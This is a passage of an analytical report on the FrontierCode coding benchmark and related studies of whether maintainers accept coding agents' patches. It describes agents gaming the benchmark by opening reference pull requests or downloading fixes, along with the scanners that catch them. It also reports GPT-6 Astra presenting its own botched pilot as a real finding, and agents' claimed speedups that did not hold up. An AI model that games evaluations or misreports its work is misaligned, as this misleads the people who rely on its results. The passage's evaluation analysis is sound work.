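| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | +1.25 points (−4.4 to +6.9) |

Neither model did clearly better in its maker's harness, though the intervals include effects of several points. In Anthropic's harness, Opus 4.8 did 9.0 points worse on the 61 tasks set in code repositories but 23.7 points better on the 19 programming-contest tasks. FrontierCode consists entirely of repository tasks, so the first figure is more relevant. But Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data and says a new experiment is needed to confirm the pattern.

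Time limits can also affect scores. Of 81 runs that Arjmandi's system cancelled for taking too long, 22 had already produced a patch that passed. Scoring every unfinished run as zero would count those patches as failures.

The choice of harness can affect token use much more than pass rate. Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. Changing the harness moved a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was statistically significant. Token use per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40.

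A larger experiment by the startup Runta combined 22 harness setups with five open models, for 27,280 runs. According to KIberblick's *Welcher Coding-Agent passt zu welchem Modell?* (2026), the choice of model explained 92.8% of the variation in cost. With the same model, the most expensive harness still cost 1.8 to 5 times as much per task as the cheapest.

None of these experiments used FrontierCode, so they only suggest the size of the effect there. A shift of a few points could reorder the closely scored top models on version 1.1, but wouldn't explain the 14-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7 on version 2.0. The effect is a bigger problem for Cognition's charts of score against cost, since a model can look expensive because of its harness.

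### Artificial Analysis reruns version 2.0

The best outside check comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which ran FrontierCode 2.0 itself and published the scores as part of its Intelligence Index on October 27, the day Cognition launched that version (Artificial Analysis, 2026). So Cognition must have shared the tasks in advance.

For that index, every model runs in the same harness, Stirrup, and tries each of the 132 tasks three times. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets a 500-turn limit and a time limit for each attempt. If the agent runs out of time, the grader evaluates the code as the agent left it, which avoids the automatic zeros that could have affected Arjmandi's cancelled runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna judges the rubric criteria that need a language model.

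The table compares the results with Cognition's. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026), published on the Chinese technology site DoNews, also includes the Gemini and DeepSeek figures, along with results for several other models.

| Model | Cognition | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 42% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 25.7% |
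| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 28% (release 1017) |

The first three scores agree to within a point and put the models in the same order. Chance could move Artificial Analysis' scores by more than that, since 396 attempts can have a standard error of up to 2.5 points. The agreement is good evidence that Cognition reported these rivals' scores accurately and that their ranking doesn't depend on the harness.

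DeepSeek's model is the exception, scoring below Gemini in Cognition's results and above it in Artificial Analysis'. The "1017" in its name suggests a newer release, which could explain the 8.7-point difference, but Stirrup may also suit the model better. Three close matches and one doubtful case are too few to show that the two full rankings agree.

Both companies use the same tasks, tests and rubrics, so a rubric that wrongly rejects good patches will do so in both sets of results. The agreement between the results is evidence that Cognition reports its scores honestly and that the scores are repeatable, but it provides little evidence about whether maintainers would merge the patches that pass.

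In November, Artificial Analysis added a version called FrontierCode-AA 2.0 to a separate ranking, its Coding Agent Index, which compares agents as people use them instead of running every model in Stirrup. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* says the tasks, tests, rubrics and integrity checks are the same as Cognition's, and the judge is again GPT-6 Luna. The index can give an agent credit for another model's work, because some agents switch to a different model if the first refuses a security task, and the grader scores the finished attempt as usual.

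According to the methodology, a patch that meets every blocker scores between 70% and 100%, depending on the non-blockers, as it would if blockers made up 70% of the weight in every rubric. Opus 5.5's score of 46% therefore means that between 46% and 66% of its attempts passed.

Claude Sonnet 5's passing patches averaged 93%. If the same rule applied in June, they met a little over three-quarters of the non-blocking criteria by weight, so despite the high average they had quite a few faults in areas such as style and readability.

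### Catching copied solutions

Artificial Analysis' methodology also explains how version 2.0 detects agents that look up the answer. A rule-based scanner searches the record of each attempt and gives a zero for using the reference solution, opening the original pull request or downloading the project's own fix. If the evidence is less clear, such as a download from a copy of the repository, and the patch would otherwise pass, a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, decides whether to give a zero.

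This makes Opus 5.5 the judge of some of its own attempts. A bias toward its own work could preserve passes that another judge would overturn, but only in the less clear cases. Having another company's model judge those cases would test for this bias cheaply.

FrontierCode's rule is stricter in one way than Terminal-Bench's. On Terminal-Bench, an agent that searches for a solution, finds nothing and then does the work itself keeps its score. On FrontierCode, an agent that opens the original pull request loses its score, even if it then writes something different. The stricter rule is easier to enforce because nobody has to decide how much the page influenced the patch.

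Artificial Analysis publishes a reward-hacking rate for each agent, the share of all attempts that would have passed but got a zero for using a prohibited source. The rate excludes flagged attempts that would have failed anyway. A low rate can mean either that an agent rarely looks for published answers or that the answers don't help it pass. The second explanation is plausible for FrontierCode 2.0, since 80% of its reference solutions differ from the code the project merged. Readers would also need the number of flags on failed attempts to see how often agents try to cheat.

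Scanners of this kind can't detect when a model reproduces a merged fix from its training data, because it can do so without opening a web page. GPT-5.2 may have done this with Django's `edit_only` parameter. Cognition often changes the solution, which offers some protection against this too.

### The missing blind review and human baseline

Maintainers wrote the rubrics, and software then predicts their decisions. 杨 incorrectly writes that maintainers score the models' patches themselves. Cognition hasn't published a study that tests the software's predictions by having maintainers review a sample of graded patches without seeing the grades.

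Such a study wouldn't be hard to run. Cognition could pick 100 patches that passed and 100 that failed, from several models, and show each diff to a maintainer of the project who hadn't written the task's rubric. Each reviewer would decide whether to merge it. The results would answer two separate questions:

- If reviewers turned down many of the passing patches, the rubrics would be missing things that maintainers care about.
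- If reviewers accepted many of the failing patches, some blockers would be too strict, or the grader would be applying them wrongly.

METR's reviewers accepted only 68% of patches that their projects had already merged, so perfect agreement is too much to expect. If reviewers accepted about the same share of patches that passed FrontierCode, those patches would be about as acceptable as merged human work. With 100 patches, the estimated acceptance rate would have a standard error of about 5 points.

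At half an hour per patch, the reviews would take 100 hours, while building the 132 tasks took more than 5,000 hours. The study would also be much better evidence than Lu and colleagues' claim of 81% fewer misclassifications.

FrontierCode also lacks scores for human contributors. Cognition says it wants to measure how well models would serve as "real independent contributors", so the natural comparison is with people doing the same tasks. Without their scores, it is unclear how good Fable 5.2's 49.1% is. The model would be close to skilled programmers new to the projects if they averaged 55%, but far behind if they averaged 95%.

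A competent person might not score near 100%, because contributors who can't ask questions would sometimes guess wrong about the unstated requirements. A fair human baseline would use outside programmers who know the language, get the same description and guidelines as the agents, and never see a rubric. Even 30 tasks would show whether people typically score closer to 55% or 95%.

### Audit trails and the case for secrecy

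Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for coding benchmarks, arguing that companies choose tools and reorganize teams based on scores whose flaws they never hear about. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees that a model scored 70% on SWE-bench Verified and assigns it some of the team's bug reports, unaware that the benchmark's publisher has disowned the benchmark.

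Ganhotra wants the rule to cover companies' private benchmarks too. One example is OpenAI's Expert-SWE, an internal test on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1%. OpenAI's announcement gave no scores for rivals and didn't say what the test contained. FrontierCode is much more open than that, but it meets Ganhotra's requirements only in part:

| What the audit trail should report | What Cognition provides |
|---|---|
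| How people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed | A detailed account of the review steps, but no count of the faults found |
| What the tests require without saying so | One full task and examples of other unstated requirements |
| Steps taken against leaks | Private tasks, altered solutions and a scanner for copied answers |
| How much uncertainty remains | Average scores, without the task-by-task results needed to calculate it |

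Ganhotra also asks for a second score on part of a benchmark when that part is cleaner than the rest. For FrontierCode, that part might be the tasks whose blockers all rely on tests and commands. The second score would show how much a ranking depends on the language model's judgment.

The case against full disclosure is strong. The tasks are expensive to build, and publishing a rubric could soon make its task useless. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose sharply within months, and Jain's audit suggests that looking up fixes contributed. Disclosure would hurt FrontierCode more than most benchmarks, because many of its criteria test whether an agent can work out something the prompt doesn't mention. For example, if a model has already learned that a bug also exists in a second function, the task no longer tests whether it would have checked there.

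But Cognition could publish much of the information outsiders need to check the benchmark without revealing any answers. It could release each model's results under anonymous task numbers, which would let outsiders calculate how uncertain one model's lead over another is. It could report how many blockers its reviewers removed and how often its judge agreed with people. It could also let independent maintainers inspect the rubrics under a confidentiality agreement, since it already trusts Artificial Analysis with the tasks.

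Cognition's leaderboard now shows version 2.0, so Cognition could also publish any of the original 150 tasks that the new version doesn't reuse. Developers would soon train models on them, but outsiders could check whether a good contributor should be expected to meet the tasks' blockers.

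## Other measurements of whether agents' code is accepted

Other researchers have measured whether people accept agents' code, using different tasks and judges. Their results help test the idea behind FrontierCode, that test pass rates overstate how much of an agent's code is usable. They are also relevant to Cognition's description of FrontierCode as the "first benchmark to measure code mergeability".

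### METR's 2025 study

In August 2025, seven months before it published its study with maintainers, METR ran a smaller version with its own staff as reviewers. It used 15 issues from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library, and 3 from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. People had needed 1.3 hours on average to resolve each one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each issue in a basic harness, without seeing the tests.

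The agent passed all the human author's tests in 38% of its runs (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the patches for five kinds of fault. A patch with any of these faults did not count as mergeable, and all 15 had at least one.

| Fault | Share of the 11 patches that failed the tests | Share of the 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main feature missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
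| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, linting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Except for the one in the first row, the faults were about as common in patches that passed the tests as in those that failed. That supports the claim about tests, but four passing patches are too few to estimate what share of such patches are unmergeable. If half were mergeable, all four would still be unmergeable about 6% of the time.

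The reviewers were strict and could reject a patch for missing documentation alone. Even if they had ignored missing tests, as METR's maintainers did in 2026, they would still have rejected all 15 patches, because each had at least three kinds of fault.

Most of the faults were fixable. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a patch mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The 26 minutes is about a third of the time people spent on the original work, so even a rejected patch might have saved some effort. METR calls these estimates very rough, and its reviewers weren't the original authors.

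These results are now mainly of historical interest because Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025. Both projects also have more demanding standards than many others.

### Was FrontierCode first?

Ten months before FrontierCode launched, METR had already judged patches by whether they were mergeable, so Cognition wasn't the first to measure mergeability. Its claim to have the first benchmark of mergeability is more defensible if "benchmark" means a test that anyone with access can rerun cheaply, which METR's human reviews don't allow.

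Like FrontierCode, Senior SWE-Bench grades more than behaviour. It counts an attempt as a "Tasteful Solve" only if it passes both a functional check and a review of taste. The calendar patch with its duplicated title function could pass the functional check but fail the review. The difference between an agent's rates of functional and tasteful solves is the share of its attempts that work but are poorly written.

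### Agents' pull requests on GitHub

*AIDev* (2026) is a dataset of pull requests by coding agents, including Cognition's Devin, and of GitHub projects' decisions on whether to merge them. It has 932,791 pull requests in 116,211 repositories. A later version has 2.7 million pull requests, but only 71,677 of them are in repositories with more than 100 stars.

*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers 11,048 closed pull requests in repositories with at least 500 stars. The projects had merged 61% of them and rejected the rest.

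The acceptance rate depends on the agent and the type of task. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found that OpenAI's Codex had an acceptance rate of 83% overall and 92% for documentation, while GitHub Copilot's overall rate was 45%. Documentation had a relatively high acceptance rate across agents. Bug fixes seem to be harder to get accepted. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects had rejected 46% of 3,225 fixes from Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude. An agent that people use mostly for documentation can therefore look better than an equally good agent that they use mostly for bug fixes.

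Acceptance rates also depend on which pull requests a paper counts. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports 68.0% for Copilot, compared with 45% in another paper, and 61.6% for Devin. It includes only closed pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on, in projects with certain licences. Ranking agents by these rates would be unwise, because one agent's rate can differ by 23 points between two papers.

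The data are also older than the papers' dates suggest. The pull requests in *Comparing AI Coding Agents* run from December 2024 to about the end of July 2025, so the agents used models older than any on FrontierCode's leaderboards.

### Why merge rates aren't comparable with benchmark scores

*Merged, Not Measured* gives an example from the scheduling program Cal.com. Somebody at the company asked Devin to speed up a function that took about six seconds. Devin opened a pull request, and three minutes later a maintainer suggested a stricter time limit for its new performance test. A second maintainer approved the patch, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after Devin opened the pull request.

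The merge counts as a success for Devin, but people at Cal.com had picked a job they wanted done and helped improve the result. FrontierCode's agents can't refuse tasks and get no comments from a reviewer.

A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose developers give an agent 100 tasks, and its first patch is mergeable on 40 of them. The developers recognize 30 of the 60 unmergeable patches as bad, discard them, and submit the remaining 70 patches. Review comments help the agent fix 15 of the 30 unmergeable patches submitted. The projects then merge 55 of the 70 pull requests, or 79%, whereas a benchmark that graded first attempts would have given the agent 40%.

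*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code in real projects. The projects merged 83.8% of them, but only 54.9% of the merged ones, or 46% of all those submitted, went in without further changes. The 46% figure is closer to what FrontierCode measures than the overall merge rate is, but it leaves out any drafts that developers discarded or corrected before opening a pull request.

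Comparing agents' pull requests with people's removes some of these problems. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that an early AIDev paper found that popular projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's. Watanabe and colleagues found the same for Claude Code when they compared pull requests from the same developers in the same projects. This comparison is fairer because a maintainer's opinion of the developer affects both groups. But the developers may have given Claude Code different kinds of work from what they did themselves.

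### Why projects turn agents' work down

METR's maintainers had to give a reason for every rejection, but projects on GitHub often reject code without giving one. *Merged, Not Measured* found no stated reason for 61% of rejected performance fixes. An earlier study that it cites looked at 717 closed pull requests of all kinds and found no visible reason for 33% of the rejections.

When researchers could identify why a pull request was rejected, the reason often had little to do with style. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* summarizes one study in which most rejections came from reviewers abandoning the pull request, duplicates, and failing builds or tests. In another study, of rejected pull requests with review comments, the most common problem was that the code didn't work properly.

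This evidence supports the claim about tests less strongly than METR's results do. Better tests could catch code that doesn't work, but no grader could predict from a patch alone that its reviewer would lose interest or that somebody else would submit the same fix first. Some of the unexplained rejections may have been about quality, but nobody can tell how many.

Acceptance also depends on where an agent submits its work. In *Merged, Not Measured*, projects merged 31% to 37% of performance fixes from agents with little or no track record there, compared with 70% from agents with a good one. The rate ranged from 33% to 84% depending on how often the project had merged other pull requests from agents. Maintainers may trust an agent that has done well before, or some projects may suit agents better.

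A merge doesn't prove that a patch is good, either. The researchers reran 30 merged performance fixes and found that:

- 18 delivered the improvement;
- 3 fell short of what the agent had claimed;
- 9 brought no significant gain or made the program slower.

Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour on inputs the tests didn't cover. In a small pilot with different selection rules, only 6 of 23 improvements claimed for rejected fixes held up when the researchers reran them.

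Actual maintainers can therefore be more lenient than FrontierCode. They also merged agents' performance fixes no more often when the fixes included tests, whereas FrontierCode's rubrics can take off points for missing or useless tests. FrontierCode's stricter standard may be better, but it makes the benchmark a less reliable predictor of what a busy maintainer would decide.

### SlopCodeBench and programs that keep growing

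The `LOG_WARNING()` blocker guards against problems in a later change that may never be made. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) includes later changes in the test. An agent writes a program from scratch to a specification, then has to extend its own code as new specifications arrive. The benchmark has 36 problems, each with three to eight stages called checkpoints, 196 in total. At each checkpoint, the agent sees its existing code but not its earlier conversation.

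In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. The first version handles only Python, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. The specifications describe only the program's inputs and outputs, so the agent chooses the design. If it scatters Python-specific logic through the first version, it will have a lot to rewrite when it adds the other languages.

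Hidden tests check what the program does, and separate software measures two faults in the code. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Structural erosion measures how much of the program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. Orlanski and colleagues give each function a "mass":

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

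Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, so every added `if` raises it. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with a complexity above 10.

Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 160 (16 × √100). The small ones have a mass of 16 each (4 × √16), or 160 together, so erosion is 50%. Erosion goes up if the agent adds its next feature as more branches in the large function, and down if it writes another small function instead.

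GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models, passing every test at 14.8% of the checkpoints, or 29 of 196. No model completed a whole problem. This measure is strict because the tests from earlier checkpoints still apply, so one early bug can make every later checkpoint fail. If only the tests for each checkpoint's core features count, GPT-5.5 passed 66.8%.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The agents' code had 2.0 times as much erosion and 2.3 times as much verbosity as the code in 473 open-source Python repositories. Instructions to write better code reduced the initial verbosity by up to about a third, but the code then deteriorated just as fast. The instructions also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average and lowered correctness by 2.3 percentage points.

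These results support the idea that tests miss problems that build up over time. They don't show that bad structure caused the later failures, because the later specifications may also have been harder. No maintainer judged whether the code was acceptable. A long function counts against an agent even if reviewers would have found it easy to follow.

Code quality should not be treated as a single ability, because models rank differently on different measurements. In this ranking, GPT-5.5 had the lowest erosion (0.49) and verbosity (0.32) of the 15 models, while Claude Opus 4.7 had 0.76 and 0.48. Yet METR's maintainers had found GPT-5 weaker than the Claude models in code quality, and Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 on FrontierCode. Differences between model versions could explain some of this, but organizing a new program well is also a different skill from fitting a small change into somebody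 else's project.

### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

Epoch AI has asked a broader version of the same question by giving models the kind of work its employees do, such as data analysis, graphic design and research planning. The models have to meet the same standards as people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to a model. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%.

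In November, Hong (2026) reported on six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

The 65% is the share of rubric items that the model met, not the share of its work that Epoch would accept. Hong and colleagues wrote of the October results that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. Under FrontierCode's scoring rule, the models would have scored zero if every rubric item were a blocker.

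A person still has to check the parts that look finished. In October, for example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, which would have misled anyone who read only the conclusion.

Epoch drops tasks that models can do, which makes "none on any task" sound worse than it is. It had already removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and it now partly automates that work. Much of what remains isn't programming, and in October the models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on open-ended work. The results are therefore good evidence that work can get a high partial score and still be unacceptable, but they don't show how often a maintainer would merge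 a patch.

The table sets these measurements beside METR's 2026 study and FrontierCode.

| Measurement | Who or what judged | What they judged | Was revision allowed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | METR's staff | 15 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | None mergeable as submitted |
| METR, 2026 | Four maintainers | 296 patches by five models | No | About 60% of test-passing patches rejected, or 42% after adjustment |
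| FrontierCode 2.0 | Software using maintainers' rubrics | Patches for 132 tasks | No | Best score 49.1% |
| Watanabe and colleagues | The projects' maintainers | 567 pull requests made with Claude Code | Yes | 83.8% merged, including 46% without changes |
| *Merged, Not Measured* | The projects' maintainers | Agents' performance fixes | Yes | 57% of closed fixes merged |
| SlopCodeBench | Hidden tests, plus software that measures code quality | Programs extended over 196 checkpoints | Agents extended their own code, without feedback from the tests | Best model passed 14.8% of checkpoints |
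| Epoch AI, November 2026 | Graders using Epoch's standard for employees | Six models' work on Epoch's own tasks | No, graded as submitted | No task met the standard; GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% |
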